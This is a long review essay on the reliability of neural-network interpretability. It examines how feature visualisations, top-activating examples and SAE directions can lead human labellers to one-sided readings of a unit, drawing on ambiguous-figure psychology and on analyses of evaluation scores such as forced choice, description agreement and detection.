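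Zhou and colleagues asked four people and two AI models to rate, on a scale from 1 to 4, how clearly sets of four images for 100 SAE features conveyed a shared concept. The human raters gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt whose generated images activate the unit. The study also counted agreement between the raters' descriptions in a method's favour. These are sensible ways to measure clarity, but four pictures of the same facet would do very well on them, and the study did not test whether its samples recover known facets.

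### What the highest point reveals

Showing more facets helps little if the pictures misrepresent how the network handles ordinary images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on GoogLeNet's output units, whose intended classes are known. At every layer, they measured how similar the activations for a class's visualisation were to those for photographs of that class. They scaled the results so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0.

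The visualisations' scores stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, then began to rise. So in most of the network, a visualisation of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since these respond to details such as edges and colours. But they expected the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, to treat a visualisation and a photograph of the same thing alike.

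Geirhos and colleagues tested only the output units of one network, with one visualisation method, so their result may not apply to internal units or newer methods. The method in *VITAL* would presumably do better, since it is designed to match activations at several layers. They also show that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything, but their theorem matters more here because it applies to visualisations that nobody has manipulated.

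Suppose a person knows which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, and wants to predict its response to other inputs. If they always guess the midpoint, they will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no strategy can guarantee a smaller error, because for any strategy there is a possible unit with the same highest and lowest points for which some prediction is wrong by at least half the range. A second theorem is that the person cannot even be sure whether a new input's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest. Both results hold even if the person knows the unit belongs to a trained neural network. They stop holding only under very strong assumptions, such as that the activation is a straight-line function of a single number.

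The made-up unit with two facets has the same highest point as a unit with only the first facet, f(x) = g₁(x). A perfect visualisation would therefore be the same picture for both, even though only the two-facet unit responds at x = 6. No viewer, however alert, could tell the two units apart from that picture.

This result strongly supports the view that the evidence is at fault, but it concerns guarantees and the worst case. The theorem requires only that units that defeat a strategy are possible, and it does not show how often training produces them. A visualisation might still be a good guide to how most units respond to most inputs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations alongside dataset examples to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it.

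### One neuron, several datasets

One weakness of dataset examples is that they depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in a language model, where the top-activating examples are sentences. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each set was consistent, so someone who had searched only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt their reading of the neuron.

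The same thing happened with other neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives three reasons why a direction can seem to encode different things in different datasets. First, each dataset covers a narrow range of language and occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the highest-scoring sentences in two datasets can be very different. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction tend to have something in common, whether or not the direction encodes it. Both annotators found patterns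 for 82% of randomly chosen directions, about the same as for neurons. Third, the annotators differed a great deal in how readily they found patterns. One recorded 23 patterns for 24 directions, and another 23 for 40.

The first two causes are faults in the evidence, while the third is a fault in the viewer. The third is nearly the opposite of lock-in, though, because these annotators may have seen patterns that were not there.

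Neuron 221 is also a less straightforward example of facets than it looks. A facet is a real cause of the unit's activation, but random directions gave equally convincing patterns, so some of the patterns for neurons may be accidents of the dataset. In any one dataset, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, but only 1.9% did so in all four. That is still far more than expected by chance, which suggests that some neurons encode something that holds across datasets. But "songs, dates and pockets" would be only a provisional label for neuron 221.

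Searching more varied data may not be enough to fix this. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes a study that used The Pile, a large collection of smaller text datasets, and checked that each set of top examples came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text. The made-up unit has the same problem, since images from the higher peak fill the top places however varied the dataset is. To find the lower peak, a researcher must also look at images with less extreme activations. A dataset makes this easy, unlike a single optimised image.

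### Directions instead of neurons

The other remedy is to choose better units. If SAEs work as researchers hope, each direction will have only one facet.

The largest direct comparison of neurons with directions of this kind is *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), an earlier study by Colin and others. The directions came from CRAFT, not from SAEs as in their 2026 study of six vision models. CRAFT finds a small set of directions that can be added together, in non-negative amounts, to approximately rebuild a layer's activations. For each of 80 ResNet50 neurons, the researchers ran CRAFT on the 300 images that activated it most and paired the neuron with one of the resulting directions.

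Participants took a forced-choice test. They saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be right half the time. The first version of the study reported 560 participants. A later revision reports 481, of whom 392 completed the experiments successfully, and replaces an experiment on synthetic images with one on a second network, VGG16. The revised results are:

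| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In every experiment, people were four to nine percentage points more accurate with directions than with neurons. Their accuracy with directions also rose in deeper layers, while their accuracy with neurons showed no significant trend.

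This supports the idea that some of the difficulty lies in the unit. It is weaker evidence that directions fix one-sided readings, because of how the researchers chose the directions. For each neuron, they kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. If the neuron had a common facet and a rare one, they would probably have kept only the common one. The remaining images would be easier to match, but nobody would have seen the rare facet.

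The neuron results also don't show what people do when they are shown both facets. Some displays probably did mix facets, because the nine strongly activating images were chosen at random from the top 150. But the participants only had to choose an image, and never had to say how many kinds of thing they had noticed.

The evidence on SAEs themselves is less encouraging. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three types of SAE on three vision models and three datasets, and calculated several measures used to judge SAEs. Most of the measures were at best moderately correlated. Two were designed to measure interpretability directly, one by how alike the images that activate a direction are, and the other by how well an AI can predict a direction's activations from a written description. These two did not correlate. The first never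 rose above 0.11, whereas earlier work on SAEs trained on whole images reported roughly 0.1 to 0.6. Chiaburu and colleagues take the results on another measure as a sign that the directions are still polysemantic.

I would not put too much weight on the low scores for written descriptions. The researchers cut each image into sixteen squares and gave the AI only captions of the squares, so a poor score could reflect a poor caption. The human check on this measure covered 16 people and two directions, "branches" and "water". Still, nobody can currently assume that a direction from a vision SAE has only one facet.

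### One cause, two readings

Even if every SAE unit responded to exactly one thing, as hoped, people could still disagree about what it was. *Local vs distributed representations* gives the example of a neuron that responds to fish scales. The images that activate it most will be photographs of fish, and those that activate it least will be of other things, such as dogs. A participant who thinks the neuron responds to fish will pass the test as easily as one who thinks it responds to scales.

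In two experiments, the researchers tried to prevent this by choosing weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. After looking through the trials by hand, they concluded that they had only partly succeeded.

Bayes' rule shows why more photographs of the same kind do not help. After someone has seen the photographs, the odds of "scales" against "fish" are

[P(photographs | scales) / P(photographs | fish)] × prior odds

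In a dataset where everything with scales is a fish and every fish has visible scales, the readings "scales" and "fish" predict the same photographs. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds between the readings do not change, however many photographs the person sees. The photographs cannot show which reading is right, even though the unit has a single cause and they leave out no facet.

The prior odds then determine the label, and those depend on the viewer and on what they labeled last. Better units therefore cannot make the viewer's habits irrelevant, because in cases like this one nothing else favors one reading over another. As with baseballs and stripes, a stimulus that separates the readings would help, such as a photograph of a snake.

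## The case that a reading is a hypothesis which prediction can correct

A labeller who can't tell from photographs of fish whether a unit responds to fish or to scales can show the network a snake. If the unit responds strongly, "fish" is wrong or incomplete. If it doesn't, that is evidence against "scales". On the third view, people should treat every reading as a hypothesis about how the unit will respond to inputs that nobody has tried yet, which anyone with access to the network can test by running it on those inputs.

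The labeller's habits then matter much less. Suppose the labeller has spent the morning on units that respond to animals, and starts out thinking "fish" twenty times as likely as "scales". Suppose also that a photograph of a snake would excite the unit with probability 0.9 if "scales" is right and 0.1 if "fish" is right. By Bayes' rule, each snake that excites the unit multiplies the odds on "scales" by 0.9/0.1 = 9. After two such photographs, if they are different enough to count as independent evidence, the odds are 81 to 20, or about four to one in favour of "scales". A third raises them to about 36 to one.

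Someone who holds this view can accept most of the evidence for lock-in. People may well get stuck on the first thing they see in a picture, but a wrong hypothesis leads to wrong predictions, and a person who checks those predictions will discover the error no matter how they arrived at the hypothesis.

### Seeing and interpreting

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made the duck-rabbit famous in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone who has only ever taken the drawing for a rabbit will say "it's a rabbit", not "I'm seeing it as a rabbit", because the second makes sense only to a person who knows of another way to see it. When the duck appears, the drawing looks different, though the viewer can tell that it hasn't changed. Wittgenstein asked whether the viewer sees something different or only interprets the drawing differently, and he inclined to the first answer. To interpret,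 he wrote, is to think, and it involves forming hypotheses that may prove false. Seeing is a state, and no later discovery could show that a viewer who saw a duck was mistaken about seeing one.

By this standard, labelling a unit is interpreting. "This unit responds to fish" can be false.

Irvin Rock made a similar distinction in 1983, using inkblots and clouds. Two people may disagree about what an inkblot resembles while seeing the same form. When the duck-rabbit reverses, the viewer sees a different form, because the front of the duck's head becomes the back of the rabbit's. Nine photographs of baseballs are more like the inkblot, because they look much the same under either reading.

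Unlike Rock, *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as* puts seeing animals in clouds in the same class as seeing the duck-rabbit as a duck. On its account, seeing the drawing as a duck is placing it nearer to ducks than to rabbits in a mental space of perceptual similarity, and the drawing is so schematic that the viewer has some choice about where to put it. Many feature visualisations are at least as vague as a cloud. If this account is right, a labeller who sees a dog's head in one has already settled on placing it near dogs before forming any hypothesis about the unit. Photographs leave less room for this choice because what they show is usually obvious.

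Two readings of a unit can also both be true, like the cat faces and car fronts of unit 55, and a researcher can keep even rival readings in view while designing a test. The two percepts of the duck-rabbit shut each other out, at least for most people. (There may be exceptions. *Seeing Double* recounts an interview in which a woman named Fran, looking at a sketch of Rubin's vase, said that she saw the faces and the vase at the same time.)

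Researchers also have more time than the people in the main experiments on uninformed observers, who looked at an unchanging picture for between thirty seconds and three minutes. A researcher can come back to a unit the next day, run new images through the network, cover up part of a photograph, or ask a colleague. A viewer's failure to reverse a figure within a minute is therefore weak evidence about whether a research group would keep a wrong label for a year. But researchers may not make these checks for many units. At one minute each, a person would need 128 hours to look at the 7,680 directions of a single SAE from the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues.

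### Two copies of the duck-rabbit

Even with percepts, wording can help a viewer see two readings at once. According to the Beckman Institute's *When a duck is also a rabbit* (2011), the idea came from a laboratory meeting where someone had drawn duck-rabbits on the board. Melinda Jensen, a graduate student, said she could see one as a duck and one as a rabbit. The others could do this only after she told them to picture one eating the other.

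Jensen and Kyle Mathewson tested this on 64 people with three ambiguous figures. They explained both readings of each figure, then showed two copies side by side and asked participants to see them as different things. About half of people cannot see both the duck and the rabbit at first glance, according to Willis (2018), in *Research on optical illusion gives insight into how we perceive the world*. Most of the participants who had failed succeeded after hearing a phrase such as "imagine the duck is about to eat the rabbit". Mathewson (2018), in *Duck Eats Rabbit*, repeated the result with a large sample and also tried a phrase that put the duck "next to" the rabbit, which did not help. Mathewson's explanation, as reported in Live Science's *What This Optical Illusion Reveals About the Human Brain*, is that "beside" does not specify which figure is the duck and which is the rabbit, whereas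 "eating" does.

Seeing an ambiguous figure one way does fairly little to stop people from seeing an identical copy differently at the same time. *A tentative I/O curve with consciousness* describes a 2020 experiment in which people saw two identical ambiguous figures in different halves of the visual field. On average, they saw the two figures differently about a third of the time.

A set of top-activating examples is like a row of copies of an ambiguous figure in that a labeller can read some of the photographs one way and the rest another. If Mathewson's result carries over, telling labellers that a unit may respond to several things would help them less than asking which photographs fit each reading. However, Mathewson's phrase named both animals, so participants did not have to discover the rabbit. The phrase helped them hold two readings, but the result gives no evidence about how people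 find the second one.

### Revising a label from memory

Researchers sometimes start to doubt a label when they don't have the pictures in front of them. They may read about someone else's unit, remember one of their own, and wonder whether they described it too narrowly. Whether they can find a second reading from memory depends partly on whether people can reinterpret a picture they are holding in mind, which is an old dispute in psychology.

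Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg reported in 1985 that people could not reinterpret a mental image of an ambiguous figure. They first taught participants to reverse other ambiguous figures. Then they showed them the duck-rabbit for five seconds, took it away, and asked them to look for a second animal in their mental image of it. None found one. All of them found it when they drew the image on paper and looked at the drawing, according to *Reinterpretation in visual imagery is possible without visual cues* (Kamermans, Pouw and colleagues, 2017). Their memories therefore held enough detail for both animals. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image, unlike a drawing, has its interpretation built in.

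Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989), in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, showed that this claim was too strong. They read out instructions for building a mental image piece by piece. For example, students imagined a capital D, turned it 90 degrees to the left and put a capital J at the bottom, which makes an umbrella. In the third experiment, 12 students guessed the final picture after every step, so that the researchers could tell whether anyone had worked it out in advance. Nobody guessed correctly after the first step, and only 4% of guesses were right after the second. When students had followed all the instructions correctly, they named the finished object 48% of the time.

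The duck-rabbit may not reverse in the mind because reversing it requires more than seeing the umbrella does. Finke and colleagues suggested that the umbrella only requires the viewer to give a new meaning to parts whose positions the instructions have already fixed. The duck-rabbit also requires the viewer to swap front and back, which may depend on early stages of vision that mental images do not reach.

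Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues (1992), in *Mental images can be ambiguous*, named these two kinds of change. In a reconstrual, the viewer reinterprets the figure's parts but keeps its top and front where they were. In a reference-frame realignment, those directions change too. Across four experiments, reconstruals of mental images were common under all conditions. Realignments also occurred, especially after a hint. Kamermans and colleagues report that 40% of participants in one experiment found the duck-rabbit's second animal.

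Most experiments that found people could reinterpret an image from memory had first shown them an example of an ambiguous figure. Some participants might therefore have looked for a second reading and noticed it while the picture was still there. To avoid this, Kamermans and colleagues had 53 people memorise figures that become something else when upside down, and explained ambiguity only afterwards. Of the 36 who had not spotted a second reading while memorising, 11 found one when asked to mentally turn the image upside down. Reinterpretation from memory is therefore possible, but most people failed at it even when told how to do it.

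Brandimonte and Gerbino ran the experiments most relevant to labels, reported in *Mental image reversal and verbal recoding* (1993). They suspected that people silently name a picture as they look at it, and that the name then interferes with their memory of it. Participants saw the duck-rabbit for two seconds, and half of them repeated "la-la" as they looked, which makes silent naming difficult. Without any hint about the second animal, 8 of the 20 who said "la-la" later found it in their mental image, compared with 1 of the 20 who kept quiet. In another experiment, 21 of 40 people who said "la-la" only while looking found the second animal, compared with 5 of 40 who started after the picture had gone. But when people had five seconds to look and full hints afterwards, the quiet group did about as well as the "la-la" group (12 of 20 against 13 of 20).

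A labeller has to name the feature. If these results apply, someone who has written "baseballs" may remember the balls and forget the stitching, and looking at the photographs again will help more than thinking harder about the label. This is easy to do if the photographs are stored beside the label.

Comparing labels to ambiguous figures probably makes the labels look harder to revise than they are. Going from "baseballs" to "stripes" doesn't require swapping front and back, so it is the kind of change people make fairly easily. A researcher can also get there by reasoning from the word alone, because baseballs have stitching that looks like stripes, while nothing about the word "duck" suggests "rabbit".

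### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If a reading is a useful hypothesis, someone who has formed it should be able to predict responses they have not seen. For a long time, few researchers tested this. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) cite the complaint that interpretability research relies too much on intuition and too little on falsifiable hypotheses. To their knowledge, their study was the first to measure how well people can predict activations in a network's intermediate layers.

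In the main experiment, ten people took a forced-choice test on units from GoogLeNet, choosing between two new photographs. The reference images they saw first were either photographs or feature visualisations. Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with visualisations, and close to 50% with no references.

One simple model of these scores assumes that a person either knows the answer or guesses. Someone who knows it on a fraction k of trials will score k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of a corresponds to k = 2a − 1. On this model, participants knew the answer on 84% of trials with photographs and on 64% with visualisations. Their interpretations of the pictures, whatever they were, carried a good deal of information about the unit.

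A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. This is weak evidence against the idea that training protects against one-sided readings, since so small a study could easily have missed a modest advantage. People did better when they had more evidence. With photographs, they scored 73% when they saw a single strongly activating one, and 91% when they saw nine along with nine of the most weakly activating. Four participants said that their first "gut feeling" about the visualisations was more reliable, which sounds more like seeing than like testing a hypothesis.

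Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the test easy by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. A participant could often succeed by spotting which one looked more like the references, without knowing what in the picture mattered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test of whether participants knew this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of it. They placed the patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy excited the unit more.

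The study used 323 people recruited online, along with two of the researchers as experts. Without references, participants scored 60%, presumably because some patches hid the main object and others hid only background. Feature visualisations raised the score to 68%, and photographs and other kinds of reference raised it to 66% or 67%. On the know-or-guess model, people knew 20% of the answers without references and 36% with visualisations. Of these tests, this one is the closest to the question of whether a unit responds to the bird or the branch, and human readings helped only slightly. The small difference between visualisations and photographs also counts against the hope that optimised images would isolate the cause of a response better than photographs do.

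The largest of these studies, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), gave the original forced-choice test to more than 1,900 people, covering 767 units in nine networks. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network, and no higher on newer or larger networks than on GoogLeNet. Feature visualisations were less helpful than photographs for all nine.

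The researchers then made the test harder for two of the networks by choosing new photographs with less extreme activations, while keeping the references the same. Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with visualisations they dropped close to chance. So the readings that people formed from a unit's strongest examples were much less useful for predicting its other responses.

Missing facets could explain part of this drop if the less extreme photographs excited the unit for a reason the references did not show. The study argues against this because a unit's activations form a single smooth hump with no separate peak at the top, so the unit should be responding to the harder photographs in the same way as to the easy ones. This argument is weaker than it looks. In the made-up unit with two facets, the best images score 10 for one facet and 9 for the other. If a dataset contained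 many photographs of each, with a range of scores, the two groups could easily merge into one hump.

In a smaller experiment from the same year, Klein and Brendel had people match five sets of natural images to find an upper bound on how interpretable visualisations make a unit. They concluded, as their paper's title states, that *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*.

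These studies tested single channels, mostly in networks no longer considered state of the art, and used visualisations from the 2017 method or adaptations of it. Since then, the 2024 and 2026 studies by Colin and others have moved from neurons to directions, and *VITAL* has tested newer visualisations on people. A control experiment has also raised doubts about how much understanding a high forced-choice score reflects. But the main finding of the early studies has held up. People who look at a unit's top-activating photographs can predict some of its responses far better than chance.

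### Who thinks of the snake?

Prediction corrected the label "fish" at the start of this section only because somebody thought to try a snake. A labeller who believes the label is more likely to try trout and tuna, with a dog for comparison, and the label would get a perfect score despite being wrong. Testing can correct it only if someone thinks of the rival reading or happens to try an input for which the two readings predict different results.

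People are not very good at thinking of rival readings, even when they know some exist. Kihlstrom, Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Orientation and Experience in the Perception of Form*, showed 2,043 American and Australian students a silhouette that can be seen as a whale or a kangaroo. They told the students it could represent more than one thing and gave them five minutes to list everything it looked like. All but four saw the whale or something similar, such as a dolphin, but only 43.7% saw the kangaroo or a similar land animal. That share was 54% among Australians and 31% among Americans, and it rose to nearly three quarters when the figure was at an angle that suited a kangaroo.

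The order of the answers is just as relevant. Students tended to name several things with the same top and front, such as a whale, a dolphin and an aeroplane, before mentally turning the figure round. This tendency was clear among the Americans but slight among the Australians. A labeller looking for alternatives to "baseballs" might likewise think of "tennis balls" and "round white objects", test them carefully, and never consider "stripes".

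A defender of the third view can answer that nobody needs to think of the rival. If a labeller tries enough varied inputs, the unit will sooner or later respond to something that "fish" does not predict, perhaps a snake or a tiled roof, and the surprise will suggest the new reading. This is a good answer, and how good depends on the sample. Suppose that a fraction r of the inputs would reveal the missing reading, and that the labeller draws n of them at random. The chance that none of them reveals it is

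(1 − r)ⁿ

If each test input has a 1% chance of revealing the second reading, a labeller who tests 40 inputs will miss it about 67% of the time, and it takes roughly 300 inputs to bring that down to 5%. If the labeller draws only from the images that activate the unit most, and all of those images show the stronger of two facets, further testing of the same kind will never reveal the other.

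## Would present tests notice a missing reading?

Besides using forced choice, researchers now judge readings by asking people to point at a feature or describe it, comparing the descriptions, and having an AI predict a unit's responses from its label. A one-sided reading can do well on all of these tests.

### Pointing and describing

The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues compared units from six vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process them together. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned to classify images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text.

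For each of 559 images of different kinds of things, the researchers picked the three SAE directions that contributed most to each model's classification of the image, which gave 1,677 trials per model. About 440 people took part online, and the analysis covers some 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the study's checks.

In the pointing task, the researchers looked up each participant's click on a heatmap of the unit's response to the new image. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for a pixel of average value. The score is

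s = 0.5 · p/m if p < m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

A click on a spot with an average response scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest response scores 1. If the unit responds to only a small part of the image, m might be 0.8, and a click at p = 0.9 would then score 0.75. The study treats 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicks on that heatmap would average 0.35.

The describing task has three measures. Plausibility is how well a description fits the photographs. The researchers cut a small square around the strongest response in each of the nine photographs, used CLIP to compare the description with each square, and averaged the nine similarities. A description of a different unit would score about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit are, measured by a model that compares sentence meanings. Confidence is the participant's own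 rating from 1 to 5.

The table gives the median for each of the first three measures (with pointing out of 100) and the average confidence.

| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
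| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on the first three measures. DINOv2's participants were the most confident, but it ranked last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. It trailed SigLIP only slightly on pointing, and when the researchers rescored the clicks with another kind of heatmap, SigLIP came last instead (57.8 against 64.9). Even so, DINOv2 did much worse than its participants' confidence would suggest.

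People can therefore feel sure of readings that aren't very good. This fits the view that viewers lock in to one reading, since they would then have little reason to doubt it. But confidence isn't a sign of error, since ViT-B drew the second-highest confidence and had the best scores for pointing and agreement. Some of the difference between models probably comes from their units. People pointed more accurately for models whose units respond to small, confined parts of an image (a rank correlation of 0.91), although six models are too few to rule out other explanations.

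Colin and colleagues treat low agreement combined with low confidence as a sign that a unit is ambiguous, and low plausibility combined with high confidence as a sign that people have confidently misread it. A one-sided reading that everyone shares would show neither pattern. It would score well on plausibility because that measure uses the same nine photographs the participants saw. If all nine show cats, "cats" fits them whether or not the unit also responds to cars.

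The small squares do help tell two readings apart when they differ in how much of an object they cover. For one unit, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" fitted the whole photographs equally well, but the longer description fitted the squares better (0.29 against 0.261). The same method might distinguish "scales" from "fish".

Pointing can't separate those two, because someone who expects a response to the fish will click on the fish and hit its scales. Pointing may be better at finding missing facets. The researchers chose each new image because the unit mattered to its classification, not because it resembled the nine photographs, so the image may show a second facet. A participant who knows only the first facet might then click in the wrong place. But finding such units would take many clicks per unit, and this study collected between one and three on average.

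### What average agreement hides

Suppose that a share p of people give the first reading of a unit and everyone else gives the second. Let a be the similarity of two descriptions of the same reading, and b the similarity of descriptions of different readings. Two people picked at random give the same reading with probability p² + (1 − p)², so the expected agreement is

b + (a − b)(p² + (1 − p)²)

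Take a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. If people split evenly between "baseballs" and "stripes", agreement is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Now suppose a second unit is hard to make out, and people write "something round", "a curved edge" and "maybe a pattern", with an average similarity of 0.5. Both units get the same score, although the first has two clear readings and people could barely read the second.

If four people in five give the first reading, agreement rises to 0.61. It reaches 0.8, the highest value possible here, when everyone locks in to the first reading and nobody notices the second.

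A participant who notices both readings can even lower the score, making the unit look slightly less interpretable. Suppose that nine people write "baseballs" and a tenth writes "baseballs or stripes", which has a similarity of 0.6 to the others. Of the 45 pairs of descriptions, 36 have a similarity of 0.8 and nine have a similarity of 0.6, so the average falls from 0.8 to 0.76.

Looking at the separate similarities would help distinguish an even split from a vague reading, because an even split produces clusters of values near 0.8 and 0.2, while a vague reading produces values around 0.5. But this takes more descriptions than Colin and colleagues collected. They had about 4,470 for roughly 1,800 units, or two or three each. When three people describe an evenly split unit, all three give the same reading a quarter of the time, and the unit then scores about 0.8. Otherwise only two of them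 agree, and it scores about 0.4.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) generates several descriptions for each unit and treats low average similarity among them as evidence that the unit is polysemantic, whereas Colin and colleagues treat low similarity as evidence that people find the unit ambiguous. Either interpretation may be right for a given unit, and the average similarity isn't enough to determine which.

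### Passing by elimination

Colin and colleagues avoided forced choice because they suspected people could pass such a test without understanding the unit. They checked this with a control experiment on two networks from the largest earlier study, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. Participants saw the usual weakly activating references, but instead of the strongly activating ones they saw images ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to.

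People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials). Both results are significantly above chance. Participants probably worked by elimination. If the weakly activating references were full of corn, for example, participants could infer that the unit was not a corn detector and reject a new image of corn.

The control changes how the two networks compare. The earlier study gave ResNet-50 a score of 83% and ViT-B/32 a score of 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline from its score and conclude that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable. The know-or-guess model gives a slightly different answer. If people who don't know the answer are right with probability c instead of one half, a score of a means that they know the answer on a fraction

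k = (a − c)/(1 − c)

of trials. With c = 0.5, k is 66% for ResNet-50 and 60% for ViT-B/32. With the measured baselines, it is 57.5% and 56.9%, which is practically a tie. The original three-point lead disappears on either calculation.

A participant with a one-sided reading can also get a trial right by elimination. Suppose the participant thinks that a unit responds only to cats, when it responds to cats and cars. The new images show a car and some corn. Neither fits the participant's reading, but the weakly activating references rule out the corn, so the participant correctly picks the car.

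A participant can also pass by matching pictures one at a time. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) automated the test with a program that picks the new image most similar to any one of the strongly activating references. If the references include both cats and cars, the program can succeed by matching either, and its score doesn't show that there are two facets. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel) has since used an automated forced-choice test on more than 70 million units, so a weakness in this kind of test affects many scores.

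### Two labels that pass a detection test

Detection is a common test for a written label. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) give an AI judge the label and a passage of text and ask whether the passage activates the unit. Only some of the passages do, so a label can score lower for being too broad or too narrow. The same test works with images.

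Suppose that 80% of the images that activate a unit show cat faces and 20% show car fronts. The test contains equal numbers of activating and non-activating images, no non-activating image shows a cat face, and the judge makes no mistakes. The label "cat faces" is then right about 80% of the activating images and all of the others, so it scores

(0.8 + 1)/2 = 90%

In general, missing a facet lowers the score by only half of that facet's share of the activating images. If the researcher takes the activating images from the top of the ranking, they may all show cats, and then "cat faces" scores 100%, the same as "cat faces or car fronts". Even if the researcher draws ten activating images at random, there is an 11% chance that none of them shows a car.

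Paulo and colleagues saw something similar when they had an AI write labels. Labels based on only the top-activating examples often described those examples accurately but failed to cover the rest of what activated the unit. Sampling from the whole range of activations fixed this in many cases, but sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much.

Suppose a unit responds to stripes, but somebody has labelled it "baseballs". If 95% of the test images contain both baseballs and stripes or neither, the label correctly predicts the unit's response to those images and scores 95%. It fails on all of the remaining 5%, the separating stimuli, which contain one without the other.

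The wrong label therefore scores higher than the incomplete one, 95% to 90%. A detection score depends on how often the test images expose a mistake, which has little to do with how serious the mistake is. If the researcher made half of the images separating stimuli, "baseballs" would drop to 50% while "stripes" stayed at 100%. In an ordinary test of 40 images, only two would separate the labels, and a judge's occasional errors could easily hide the difference.

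### Removing half of a label

A better formula might make the gap easier to see. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 ways of scoring a label, starting with labels that matched their units well. One test removed the label from a random half of the inputs it applied to, and the other added it to random inputs until it covered twice as many. A useful score should fall in both tests.

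They illustrate the problem with six images and a neuron that responds to pets. Two of the images show dogs, and the others show a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the activating images that the label covers. Precision is the share of the covered images that activate the neuron. Overlap is the number of images that both activate the neuron and are covered by the label, divided by the number that meet at least one of these conditions.

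| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of precision, recall and overlap, only overlap singles out the label "pet". "Dog" has perfect precision even though it leaves out the cat, and "animal" has perfect recall even though it includes the flamingo.

Of the 18 scores, five passed both tests: overlap, F1 (which combines precision and recall), correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. When half of the label was missing for real units, precision fell noticeably in only 46% of cases, and accuracy in only 24%. Accuracy does badly because most units rarely respond. If a unit responds to one image in a thousand, a label that misses half of those images is still correct for 99.95% of all images.

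Tests that generate new inputs from the label have a more basic problem. If an AI makes test images from the label "dog", it will produce dogs, the neuron will respond to them, and the test won't show that the neuron also responds to cats. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests favour labels that are too specific. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes the same bias for language models. It also describes the opposite bias in tests that use known activating examples, where a slightly broad label does well.

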